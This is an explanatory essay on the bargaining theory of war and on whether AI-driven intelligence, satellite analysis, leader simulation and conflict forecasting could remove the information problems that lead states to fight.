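# Whether AI-enabled intelligence and forecasting could remove information-based causes of war

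## Why would lack of information lead states to war?

The bargaining theory of war explains armed conflict as a failure of negotiation. When two states disagree over territory, influence or some other prize, both will lose lives and money if they fight, so both should prefer a deal that roughly matches the war's likely result. Explaining a war therefore requires explaining why the two governments failed to settle, as well as what they disagreed about. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes this theory as a change of paradigm that began in the mid-1990s and has since reached the standard textbooks. Earlier scholars looked for the attacker's motive and asked whether victory had been worth the losses. That approach had trouble explaining why wars are rare even though motives are common, since most pairs of states, including some with real conflicts of interest, did not fight each other.

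Each government knows things about its own forces and willingness to fight that its rival does not, and each has reasons to hide or distort them. An information-based cause of war is one that would vanish if both sides knew, and could believe, the same facts about strength and willingness to fight. Artificial intelligence can help produce such facts, or at least estimates of them, by assessing how a rival's forces would perform, estimating the probability of war, and monitoring bases and troop movements. If ignorance starts wars, AI that reduces ignorance might prevent some of them. Whether it could depends on exactly how missing information contributes to war, which political scientists have worked out in some detail.

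### The settlement that ought to exist

The modern form of the argument owes most to James Fearon, a political scientist then at the University of Chicago. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, began from the observation that states fight wars even though wars are costly. Leaders may be irrational, or they may enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. Fearon thought both explanations important but set them aside to ask whether leaders who weigh the costs and act for their state as a whole could still end up fighting. Even the victor would have done better to get the same result without fighting, and so would the loser, so both had something to gain from a deal beforehand. An expectation of gaining more than they lose is therefore not enough to explain why such leaders fight.

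In a simple model, states A and B dispute something divisible, such as a stretch of land, with a total value of 1. A's share is x and B's is 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. War costs the two states cA and cB respectively, in the same units as the prize. Each cost is relative to how much the state values the land, so a state that cares little about the land has a high cost even if it expects light damage. A lower c therefore represents greater resolve, meaning that the state will bear more to get or keep what is in dispute.

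Fighting is worth p − cA to A on average, and 1 − p − cB to B. So A prefers a settlement to war whenever x is greater than p − cA, and B prefers it whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, that is, whenever x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − cA and p + cB to war. These divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so it exists as long as fighting costs anything. A change in p shifts the range without narrowing it, so a stronger state can expect a better deal, but its strength alone gives neither side a reason to fight.

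Fearon gives the example of two players who can share $100 if they agree on a split. Either can instead start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both do better with any whole-dollar split that gives each at least $31.

The result depends on several assumptions, which Fearon defends. There must be a true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it. Leaders must not prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half (Fearon allows Hitler as a possible exception). The prize must also be divisible. Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy city, seem not to be, but states can compensate each other with money or concessions on other matters. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain before going to war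 over it. States could also draw lots for an indivisible prize, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Such deals are hard to make in practice, and nationalism has made land much harder to trade than it was for eighteenth-century princes. Still, anyone who claims that no agreement was possible has to show why these methods would have failed.

### Hidden strength and hidden resolve

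If a range of good settlements nearly always exists, governments must sometimes fail to find it. One reason is private information, which is what a state knows about its own capabilities, plans or resolve that its rival does not. Private information about strength affects p, the chance of winning, while private information about resolve affects the c terms. The two can lead to war in different ways, and strength is much easier to observe from outside than resolve.

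In an older argument about strength, the historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." A review in Kirkus Reviews quotes the book's claim that "war itself is a dispute about measurements" and notes its corollary, that peace returns once the fighters roughly agree on who is stronger.

The $100 game shows how such a disagreement can rule out a deal. If each player feels certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can give both of them that much. The optimism has to be fairly large, though. If each player puts its own chance of winning at 60 percent, each wants at least $40, which leaves room for a deal. At 70 percent each, there is no room left. In general, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs of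 war, measured as a share of the prize. Higher costs therefore mean that the two sides must be more overoptimistic for war to start.

Blainey also thought that states which agree about relative strength are very unlikely to fight. Fearon disagrees, because uncertainty about resolve can produce a war without any dispute about strength. Suppose both sides know that p = 0.5 and that war would cost A 0.1, but A does not know whether war would cost B 0.1 (a resolute B) or 0.4 (a reluctant B). A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights, accepting if the two options are equally good. A resolute B will accept losing up to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 of the prize, and a reluctant B up to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. A's sensible choices are therefore a safe demand of 0.6 and a bold demand of 0.9.

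| | If B is resolute | If B is reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 0.6 | B accepts; A gets 0.6 | B accepts; A gets 0.6 |
| A demands 0.9 | B fights; A's war is worth 0.4 | B accepts; A gets 0.9 |

Let q be the probability A assigns to B being reluctant. The bold demand has an expected value of 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.5q, which is more than the certain 0.6 whenever q is above 0.4. If q is 0.5, the bold demand is worth 0.65, so A makes it, and war follows half the time.

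Neither state has made a mistake. A knows that war would be wasteful and that a peaceful deal exists with either kind of B. But if A always makes the safe demand, it gives up 0.3 whenever B would have yielded more, so A accepts some risk of war to avoid that loss. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this a risk-return trade-off and treats it as the usual form that information problems take. The cost of war does restrain A, which at q = 0.5 would do better with the safe demand if its own cost were above 0.2. Fearon proves a more general version in which B's cost can fall anywhere in a continuous range. In that version, A's best demand always carries some risk of war if A's own cost is low enough.

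If A knew for certain which type of B it faced, it would demand 0.6 from a resolute B and 0.9 from a reluctant one, and there would be no war in either case. Partial information prevents war less reliably, because it can push q across the 0.4 threshold in either direction. Certainty would give a reluctant B the worst terms it would accept, so a reluctant B has a strong reason to keep A from finding out which type it is.

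### Why honest talk is not enough

The obvious remedy is for B to say which kind it is. Suppose A believed whatever B announced. A reluctant B that truthfully admitted its reluctance would face a demand of 0.9 and keep 0.1. By claiming to be resolute it would face a demand of 0.6 and keep 0.4. So it claims to be resolute, just as a resolute B would, and A learns nothing from hearing it. Fearon shows that this holds well beyond the example. When an announcement costs nothing to make, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war stays where it was. (The proof covers cases in which A does not choose its demand at random; Fearon conjectured that the rest behave the same way.)

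The reluctant B has what the theory calls an incentive to misrepresent, meaning that it can expect to gain from exaggerating, understating or hiding its true position. The familiar form is bluffing about resolve, but states also hide strength, as Japan did before its war with Russia in 1904, because a secret advantage is most useful in battle. Lake and Wan give the example of a brilliant battle plan. Seeing the plan might persuade the likely loser to concede, but showing it would let the loser prepare and so destroy the advantage. The loser would also discount any plan it received, because it knows that no sensible rival would hand over its real one.

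Fearon does not blame war on ignorance alone, because two governments that merely lacked facts about each other could exchange them, and both would gain by doing so. When states lack information about each other, the cause of war has to be "whatever it is that prevents its disclosure". Lake and Wan add that if rivals cannot know each other's private information, outside observers cannot either, so wars that start this way will be hard to predict.

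States can make themselves believed through costly signals, which are actions that a state with less strength or resolve would not find worth taking. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances and making public threats that would hurt a leader politically if they proved empty. But the actions that best distinguish resolute states from bluffing ones often make war more likely. A resolute state fears war less, so running a real risk of war is a good way to prove resolve. Fearon concludes that signaling may therefore raise the danger of war by miscalculation.

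Some indirect evidence supports the idea that openness helps prevent war. Democracies rarely fight each other, and according to Lake and Wan, the political scientist Kenneth Schultz attributes this to the transparency of democratic politics, which gives rivals more information. Other scholars have explained the same pattern by shared norms, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

### Would rational governments with the same facts agree?

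So far, the two sides have disagreed because they know different things. The economist John Harsanyi thought that rational people disagree only for this reason, so two rational sides with exactly the same information would agree about who would win. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (Harsanyi 1968) analyzes games in which all the players start from the same probability distribution and come to hold different beliefs because each adjusts it to fit what they have learned.

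Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start from the same probabilities and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if they are based on different evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know the estimates, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

Aumann gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Two people each toss it once in secret. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each works out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each may have tossed the coin several times, each learns less from the other's number, since 2/3 could reflect one toss or four. They then keep revising and exchanging their estimates, and the theorem implies that the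 estimates will eventually match, without either person having to describe the tosses.

Applied to war, this means that two rational governments could not openly keep disagreeing about p, because each would treat the other's confidence as evidence. But in Aumann's account, the estimates become common knowledge when the two people "tell each other their posteriors and trust each other" (a posterior is an estimate revised in light of evidence). Rivals in a crisis lack that trust. A government that reports a 70 percent chance of winning may be bluffing, so its rival will give that number little weight. The same incentive to misrepresent therefore prevents them from reaching agreement by sharing their estimates.

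Real governments also fall short of the rationality that the theorem assumes. Blainey attributed mutual optimism to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact". Aumann noted that people who respect each other's judgment often disagree strongly, and suspected systematic errors of reasoning, including disregard for unpleasant evidence. Fearon adds that war is so complex that two groups of analysts with identical information on tanks, doctrine and morale could reach different conclusions. He calls this bounded rationality, a limit on the ability to reason, and distinguishes it from private information.

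This distinction matters for AI because the two kinds of disagreement have different remedies. Better analysis of facts that both sides already have might reduce disagreement that comes from complexity, but disagreement that comes from secrets ends only when someone discloses or discovers them.

Fearon leaned towards the view that states disagree about their relative strength more because war is complex than because capabilities are secret. He argued that if secret capabilities often decided wars, a rational leader who met unexpected stubbornness in a crisis would conclude that the rival must be stronger than it looked. He knew of no clear case in which the diplomatic record showed a leader reasoning that way, although leaders very often revise their views of a rival's resolve. This is one scholar's reading of the archives, not a systematic count, and leaders may have had such thoughts without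 writing them down. If he is right, though, better analysis could reduce a fair part of the disagreement about strength. It could not reduce disagreement about resolve, or at least not in the same way, because the relevant facts are in the minds of a few leaders who gain by concealing them.

### July 1914

Fearon's main illustration is the crisis that led to the First World War. Austria-Hungary's government wanted to crush Serbia after Bosnian Serb nationalists murdered Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June 1914. In early July, Germany promised its support even if Russia intervened. How dangerous this was depended largely on resolve, that is, on whether Russia would fight for Serbia and whether Britain would fight beside Russia and France.

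In July 1914, German leaders could have asked Russia whether it would fight over Serbia, but they had little reason to believe the answer. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that Russia could not accept threats or military action against Serbia. Three days earlier, Jagow, the German secretary of state, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." The warning changed little in Berlin because Russia would have given it whether or not it meant to fight.

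The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, also concealed how firmly Germany stood behind Austria, because Germany would otherwise look like the aggressor and lose support among its own Social Democrats and in Britain. For the same reason, he avoided asking London directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with peace conference proposals by the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey. Fearon suggests that Grey therefore may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, the day after Austria declared war on Serbia.

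All this fits the theory well, but the British side fits less well. The historian Annika Mombauer, in 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, explains that Grey could not declare Britain's position because the Cabinet was divided, and it remained so until Germany's violation of Belgian neutrality gave it a reason to fight. Grey also feared that a firm promise would make France and Russia bolder. So for most of July, even perfect intelligence from inside the Cabinet could not have revealed whether Britain would fight, because the Cabinet had not decided.

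It is also doubtful that a clear answer from Britain would have changed much. Mombauer (2016), in *Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War*, points out that Grey told the German ambassador on 9 July that Britain would not be found on the side of an aggressor, but Berlin habitually ignored its ambassador's warnings. Mombauer concludes that Germany would have preferred British neutrality but was going ahead regardless. That may be slightly too strong, because when a misunderstanding on 1 August raised hopes that Britain would stay out, Berlin made last-minute attempts to send its troops only to the east. Bethmann had also tried, late and feebly, to restrain Austria once British entry looked certain. So British resolve did matter in Berlin, though perhaps more to how Germany would fight than to whether it would. It is hard to find even that much influence in Vienna.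 The Austrians had written their ultimatum so that Serbia would refuse it, and they went to war even though Serbia accepted almost all of it.

German leaders also had a motive for war that better information would not have removed. They believed that they could still defeat Russia in 1914, but that its larger army and better railways would make it too strong within a few years. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it, even though both sides know all the facts. A rising state cannot bind itself not to demand better terms once it is stronger, so a declining state may prefer to fight while it still can.

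Russia could have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans, but Fearon judges that nobody could have enforced such a promise and it was hardly worth proposing. Still, he does not think Germany's fear of Russia's growth caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. This fear made them more willing to gamble, and uncertainty about Russian and British resolve let them think their odds were decent.

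Powell argues that scholars have relied too heavily on information to explain war. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, seventy lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, the two sides usually have an accurate picture of each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve, so private information can hardly explain why they keep fighting. Powell's other example is Britain before the Second World War. In the early and middle 1930s British leaders did not know how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions partly in the hope of finding terms that would satisfy Germany. By 1939 most of that uncertainty had gone. They had learned that Germany would demand more than they were willing to concede, and they went to war. The simple bargaining model rules this out, because in it a fully informed state always prefers conceding to fighting, however large the concession.

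## What could AI reveal about a rival's strength and intentions?

Even if private information explains only some wars, AI that uncovered it might prevent those. The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes the hopeful case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, an American research organization. The chapter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Kreps means a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many kinds of problem. Kreps writes that "uncertainty rather than capability drives miscalculation." She thinks the race between the United States and China to build AGI, which many people fear, is less dangerous than a long period beforehand in which neither country knows how far the other has got.

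The argument starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe. A government that cannot tell whether a rival's new weapon is for defense or attack will assume the worst and arm in response. It may even decide that striking early is safer than falling behind. Kreps blames this uncertainty for the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, including those over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

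AGI could help by simulating how a crisis would unfold. Leaders considering a blockade could use it to estimate the effects on domestic politics, the chance that proxy forces would widen the conflict, and how the other side would interpret the move. Kreps expects governments and companies to build their own simulators rather than use one run by the United Nations. They would not need to share goals, but they would agree on common input assumptions, stress tests and output formats. If their simulators gave similar forecasts of a blockade's effects, diplomats could at least start from the same expectations.

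All this assumes what Kreps calls "a moderate level of transparency", in which governments and leading companies could see how each other's systems score on benchmarks and how much computing power went into training them, while designs and training data could stay secret. Kreps admits that states might not cooperate. A state that opens up while its rival stays closed could be left at a disadvantage, and China, for example, might calculate that it benefits from secrecy. She argues that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake, so they could open up in small, verifiable steps.

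Kreps also considers how the simulators could fail. Slow, secretive development could produce many opaque "almost-AGIs" that increase uncertainty. A shared system could spread a flawed assumption to everyone who relies on it, and a made-up answer could pass through several stages of decision-making and cause an unintended escalation. Kreps proposes tracking computing power and energy use, auditing hardware, releasing open models that outsiders can inspect, and having militaries test the systems early and agree on what to do when they fail. These measures might catch many malfunctions. They would be less effective against a wrong assumption built into every simulator, because the simulators' results would all match. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that fast development is itself dangerous, because competition leads developers to cut corners on safety.

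A more basic limit is that even a perfect simulator would not reveal how resolute a rival is. In the earlier example, state A thought B equally likely to be resolute or reluctant. The simulator would only confirm that the bold demand was A's better bet, and war would still follow half the time. This would be true even if both governments ran the same simulator and agreed on the consequences of every move. To reduce private information, AI has to help uncover facts that the rival has not disclosed, and some of those are much easier to find than others.

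### Counting forces and following their movements

Ships, aircraft and bases are the easiest parts of a rival's strength to observe. Satellite images show what is in the open at one place and moment, and a computer-vision model can learn from labeled examples to find and count particular types of aircraft or ship. Between images, analysts can follow the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast to avoid collisions, called AIS for ships and ADS-B for aircraft. Military crews can switch these signals off, but each source may fill gaps in the other. For example, an image may show a warship that isn't broadcasting, and a refueling plane's track may suggest where fighters are operating with their signals off.

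Chinese companies tracked American forces before and during the 2026 war in Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces*, from April 2026, describes two of them. MizarVision uses AI to analyze Chinese and Western data. Images attributed to it showed the American buildup just before the war, including the passage of two aircraft carrier groups and the numbers and types of aircraft gathering at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Jing'an Technology said that in a few days it had cross-checked ship and flight data to locate more than 100 American warships and dozens of aircraft, and had recorded over 100,000 movements.

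The companies have an interest in exaggerating what they can do. Jing'an also published what it said was a recording of communications between two American stealth bombers, then deleted it. American officials doubt that such firms can break into those communications. A person in China's private defense industry told the newspaper that MizarVision has no real-time access to American imaging satellites, and that it differs from other companies in looking specifically for the American military.

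So far, AI has mostly made this work faster and cheaper. *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026) describes a Chinese system in which an AI "brain" directs a set of analysis tools. Its developers say it analyzes satellite images faster and gets past obstacles without human help. Training a useful model can also be fairly cheap. *Китайський супутниковий ШІ навчали на чипах Nvidia* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that researchers at the satellite company Chang Guang used just 16 Nvidia chips to train CGEarthEye, a model that helps find aircraft, ships and military targets on the ground in images from the company's Jilin-1 satellites.

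States can also buy satellite surveillance that they could not easily carry out themselves. According to leaked Iranian military documents reported by InternetUA, Iran's Revolutionary Guards agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of one Jilin-1 satellite. They reportedly used it to watch American bases before and after strikes in March 2026 that damaged five refueling planes in Saudi Arabia. China denies that the satellites had any link to Iranian operations. The United States has also tied Chinese imagery to an Iranian missile strike that killed three American soldiers, as Sunil reported in *Chinese satellite intel linked to Iranian strikes that killed three American soldiers* (2026).

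AI's role in these strikes is less certain. CNBC reported that Nvidia's chips had helped train the satellite's AI to identify military targets (quoted in Political Wire, *Nvidia Chips Trained Satellite Targeting U.S. Bases*, 2026). But the available records do not establish that Iran used this AI in the operation (The Defiant, *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery*, 2026).

Counts of ships and aircraft are also the easiest estimates to check. A second satellite can photograph the same airfield, and a carrier eventually returns to port. But images show little of what is under a roof or under water, and a count of launchers does not reveal how many missiles are in storage. Commercial images may also become scarcer during a crisis, when they are most useful. The American imagery company Vantor told the Inquirer that during conflicts it limits requests for pictures of areas where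 American and allied forces are operating.

The Iran case also shows that an accurate count of a rival's forces may do little to prevent war. The American buildup was on social media before the attack, so the size of the force was not much of a secret, but the attack went ahead. Better information might still help, because the two governments may have disagreed about much else, including how the forces would perform and how much damage each side would accept.

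### Estimating how forces would perform

Two governments can agree on how many tanks each side has and still disagree about who would win. Political scientists have long estimated relative power with the Composite Indicator of National Capability. As Williams explains in *The Balance of Power and War*, this index measures a country's share of the world total of six things: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and urban population. To compare two countries, researchers often use the capability ratio, which is one country's score divided by the sum of both. A country that scores 0.06 has a ratio of 0.75 against one that scores 0.02, but this does not mean it would win three times out of four.

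The ratio is a poor predictor of who will win. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) compared it with the outcomes of past militarized disputes, confrontations in which a state threatens, displays or uses force. They found it "barely better than random guessing". They then used machine learning to build a better measure from the same data. The standard index gives its six components equal weight, whereas the models could learn from past disputes which components mattered and how they worked together.

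Kenkel and Carroll's *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power* explains how they built the Dispute Outcome Expectations score. They filled gaps in the historical statistics with several sets of plausible estimates, trained a range of machine-learning models on the completed data, and combined the models into an ensemble. Williams describes the score as the probability that A wins if A and B fight, which makes it a direct estimate of p in the bargaining model.

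The new score predicted outcomes "an order of magnitude better" than the old ratio. The old ratio barely improved on guessing, however, so a score ten times better can still make many errors. When Carroll and Kenkel substituted the new score for the standard measure in 18 earlier analyses, the analyses usually fitted the data better, including data held back for testing. The substitution also overturned the conclusion of a 2008 study about when states fight. With the new score, conflict was always most likely when the state with the smallest share of the disputed benefits had most of the power. Bargaining theory predicts this, because a strong state with a small share has the most to gain by fighting for a larger one.

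Williams is less impressed by new measures of power in general. He notes that they all correlate strongly with one another and that choosing one over another rarely makes a massive difference to a study.

Even a mediocre estimate could help if both sides gave it some weight and it reduced their combined overoptimism enough. In the $100 game, each player pays $20 to fight. If each puts its own chance of winning at 75 percent, each wants at least $55, so no deal is possible. Suppose a public model gives each a 50 percent chance, and each player moves halfway to that estimate. Each now expects to win 62.5 percent of the time and wants at least $42.50, so they can settle. However, a player with a secret weapon would have good reason to ignore a model that didn't account for it.

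*Modeling "Effectiveness" in International Relations* offers an alternative to machine-learned scores for learning about military strength from past conflicts. It uses a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also suited to ranking chess players. The model gives each state a hidden ability, and the chance that one state beats another is its own ability divided by the sum of the two. A state with an ability of 3 would beat one with an ability of 1 in 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent, of their contests. The method estimates the abilities that best explain who beat whom.

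Alliances make a rival's strength harder to estimate, because a coalition's strength is not just the sum of its members' strengths. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025) treats a coalition's power as depending on its members' effort as well as their raw capabilities, and each member may leave the hard fighting to the others. The study estimates military effectiveness from how international disputes escalated and ended, and finds that demographic and economic characteristics matter most, while type of government and geopolitics matter less. But the effort a country will make in the next war depends partly on how much it cares about the result, so estimating a coalition's strength also requires estimating its members' resolve.

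The same problem affects any score trained on the outcomes of past disputes. A strong state may back down because it cares little about the prize, and the data will then show a win for the weaker side. Today's AI could use much more than six national statistics, including reports on exercises, maintenance and recent combat, but it would still have few wars to learn from, and hardly any between states armed as the great powers are now. Researchers can test a model on disputes left out of its training data, but they cannot test its estimate for a particular future war until that war happens. Morale is hard to measure beforehand, and only a few officers may know the battle plan or how well a new weapon really works.

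### Uncovering plans

A government preparing to attack usually has to move troops, fuel and ammunition, and monitoring can reveal much of this. But a government may make the same preparations to threaten a rival or defend itself. According to IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, only about 19 percent of the international crises since 1945 that began with nonviolent military moves, such as mobilizations and shows of force, led to serious clashes or full-scale war. A rival that sees a mobilization therefore learns much less about what the other government has decided to do than about what it could do.

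The Chinese firm MizarVision says that it tracked the American military escalation "months in advance" of the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Yet the operation caught Beijing off guard, and analysts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this was a sign Chinese firms may be overstating their abilities. They may well be right, but even if MizarVision did see the buildup, it could not have told from the ships and aircraft that the plan was to seize Maduro, or when.

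Better evidence of plans comes from documents, intercepted messages and people with access to the decision. AI can help an intelligence agency search this material. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said AI models had helped analysts with both secretly acquired information and the large volume of public sources, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. An earlier CIA tool used only public and commercially available data to write summaries with references and answer analysts' follow-up questions, Fortune (2024) reported. The agency's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, described the technology as an assistant for finding "the needle in the needle stack" and said analysts must be able to mark with certainty where information came from.

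Such tools are most useful when the important report is already in the files but nobody has noticed it, and much less useful when no spy or sensor has picked up the plan. A paper from Brookings (2020) distinguishes prediction (filling in missing data) from judgment (deciding how much each possible outcome is worth). *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in *International Security*, argues that as machine learning makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable. Both works are mainly about how a military uses AI for its own decisions, but the distinction also applies to reading a rival. To predict a rival's plan, an AI system has to predict the rival's judgment, often from data that the rival controls.

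Sometimes a government has not yet made a plan, as with the British Cabinet in July 1914, and AI could only estimate what it will decide later. Estimates of a government's plans are also harder to check than counts of its forces. Analysts can compare an attack with what they expected, but if no attack comes, they may have to wait decades for the archives to show whether the government changed its mind or never meant to attack.

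### Reading resolve and red lines

Resolve is the hardest thing for AI to assess, and it may be the most important. Kreps argues that relations between great powers become unstable largely because of uncertainty about how rivals interpret risk, respond to pressure and set their red lines, meaning the actions they would fight to stop. Past crises also suggest that leaders' views of the stakes matter a great deal. According to IGCC, crises since 1945 escalated to serious clashes or war about 69 percent of the time when leaders thought a threat was existential, compared with a little over 40 percent of crises overall. Scholars can use records to judge afterwards how serious leaders thought a threat was, but a rival has to judge this during the crisis, while those leaders are trying to influence its opinion.

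The CIA spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, The Star reports. It supports the agency's older practice of writing profiles that predict how leaders will behave, based on public information and reports from spies. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised the tool for being quick and cheap to build. The article gives no figures on how often the virtual leaders respond as the real ones would.

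Such figures would be hard to produce. A leader may face only a handful of serious crises, each with different stakes, and may learn from each one. Analysts could test a virtual leader on many everyday decisions, such as votes, appointments and responses to sanctions. Good results would be encouraging but would not show that the model could predict whether the real leader would accept a large war.

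A leader's speeches and threats are among the richest sources for a model, but they can mislead because leaders often make them to influence rivals. A reluctant B talks just like a resolute one, so a chatbot trained on B's public statements might imitate them perfectly without helping anyone tell which kind of B it is. Past actions that required sacrifices from B are better evidence, as are private conversations if a spy can report them. But even B's leaders may not know how they would react to heavy losses.

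The example of A's two demands shows roughly how accurate a model of a leader would have to be. Suppose that A initially sees a 50 percent chance that B is reluctant, and that an AI model identifies either kind of B correctly 80 percent of the time. A then makes the bold demand only when the model classifies B as reluctant. War happens only when B is resolute and the model is wrong, so the risk falls from 50 percent to 10 percent. But a model that was right only 55 percent of the time would change nothing. Even when it classified B as resolute, A would still see a 45 percent chance that B was reluctant, which is above the 40 percent threshold for the bold demand. In this example, the model has to be right more than 60 percent of the time to affect A's choice.

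An accurate model can also make war more likely. If A had initially believed there was only a 30 percent chance that B was reluctant, it would have made the safe demand and avoided war. If the 80 percent model answers "reluctant," A's estimate rises to about 63 percent, and A makes the bold demand. Using the model therefore raises the overall risk of war from zero to 14 percent, even though A uses good evidence correctly. In practice, A would not know the model's accuracy either, and might trust it too much or too little.

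### Seeing a rival's own AI

AI also gives states something new to hide. In the September 2025 essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney notes that satellite images and public sources can give a fair estimate of a rival's data center capacity, but it is far harder to tell from outside which algorithms are running there and what the resulting systems can do. Delaney expects this to become harder still as developers keep their most advanced models internal for longer, though well-placed spies could still give a government a decent idea of a rival's capabilities and plans.

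Kreps agrees that AI lacks visible indicators such as missile counts, since much of its progress is in datasets, private code and computing clusters. This is a problem for her own proposal. Tracking computing power and energy use would show the scale of a rival's effort, but the same computing power can produce better or worse systems, for civilian or military use. Published test results would reveal more about capability, but only for the models developers choose to test and report. The moderate transparency that Kreps assumes would therefore have to include the best internal models, which states and companies have the strongest reasons to keep secret.

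Experts can disagree widely about AI capabilities even when much of the evidence is public. In the 2025 collection, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Two governments with secret programs could disagree at least as much about each other's AI capabilities. The more a war depends on AI, the more such a disagreement will affect their estimates of who would win, even if they can count each other's ships and aircraft accurately.

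Delaney thinks more common knowledge about advanced AI would probably make war less likely, but is not sure. A country that learned how far ahead its rival was might become more worried and more willing to fight. Delaney considers commitment problems the greater danger, because a country that gained a decisive lead through AI could break any earlier promise.

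## How well can AI forecast wars?

AI might help rivals avoid war by forecasting it, even if it never uncovers their secrets. Conflict forecasts assign probabilities to the start, spread or severity of armed conflict, and most systems base these on patterns in many past conflicts. If two governments were heading for a war that neither wanted, a forecast they both trusted could warn them in time to look for a deal.

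VIEWS is a public forecasting system from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), Britain, Germany and Canada already use it for internal planning. PRIO rarely finds out how the forecasts affect decisions, because governments consider the subject too sensitive to discuss.

### What the systems predict

VIEWS forecasts deaths in state-based conflicts, in which a government fights rebels or another government. ACLED, an organization that records political violence around the world, runs the Conflict Alert System (CAST), which forecasts the number of violent events. ConflictForecast, a project by economists in Barcelona and Cambridge, estimates the chance that violence will break out and relies heavily on news reports.

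| | VIEWS | CAST | ConflictForecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts | Deaths | Battles, explosions and attacks on civilians | Chance of violence; deaths per person |
| Places | Countries; small grid squares in Africa and the Middle East | Countries and provinces | Countries and small grid squares |
| Looks ahead | Up to 36 months | Six four-week periods | 3 and 12 months |
| Main inputs | Past violence, social and political statistics | Past violence, armed groups, ceasefires, social and political statistics | Past violence, news topics |

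All three learn from past cases. ACLED's *CAST methodology* explains that CAST counts the violent events in each province in every four-week period since January 2018. Its machine-learning model uses these counts along with other facts about each province, such as nearby violence, which kinds of armed group have been active, and infant mortality. It learns which combinations tended to be followed by more or less violence. CAST then adjusts its provincial forecasts so that they add up to the national total, and uses the size of its past errors to set a high and a low scenario. ACLED (2025) reported that CAST forecast 15,074 violent events worldwide for June 2025.

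ConflictForecast converts news into numbers before making a forecast, as Mueller, Rauh and Seimon (2024) describe in *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*. A program sorts the vocabulary of more than five million articles into 15 topics, such as economics, by finding words that tend to appear together, then calculates how much of each country's news falls under each topic. These shares and the country's history of violence go into a random forest. This model combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. The researchers don't specify in advance which news is a danger sign. They think leaving this open works better when the signs are hard to foresee, especially signs that the risk is low.

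Nobody knows exactly how far ahead such systems can make useful forecasts. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which tests a newer model against VIEWS, adopts a six-month forecast horizon. It suggests that three months may be too short for a warning system and that twelve is probably too long for reliable prediction.

### How to score a forecast

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87 percent of the country-months (one country in one month) in its data have no deaths in conflict. For grid squares the figure is 99 percent. A system that always predicted zero deaths would usually be right, but it would never warn of a conflict.

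The 13 research teams in the challenge were therefore asked to forecast a range of possible death tolls, each with a probability. The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. If a forecast is a single number, its score is the difference between that number and the actual death toll. If a forecast covers several numbers, its score gets worse as more of the probability lies far from the actual toll.

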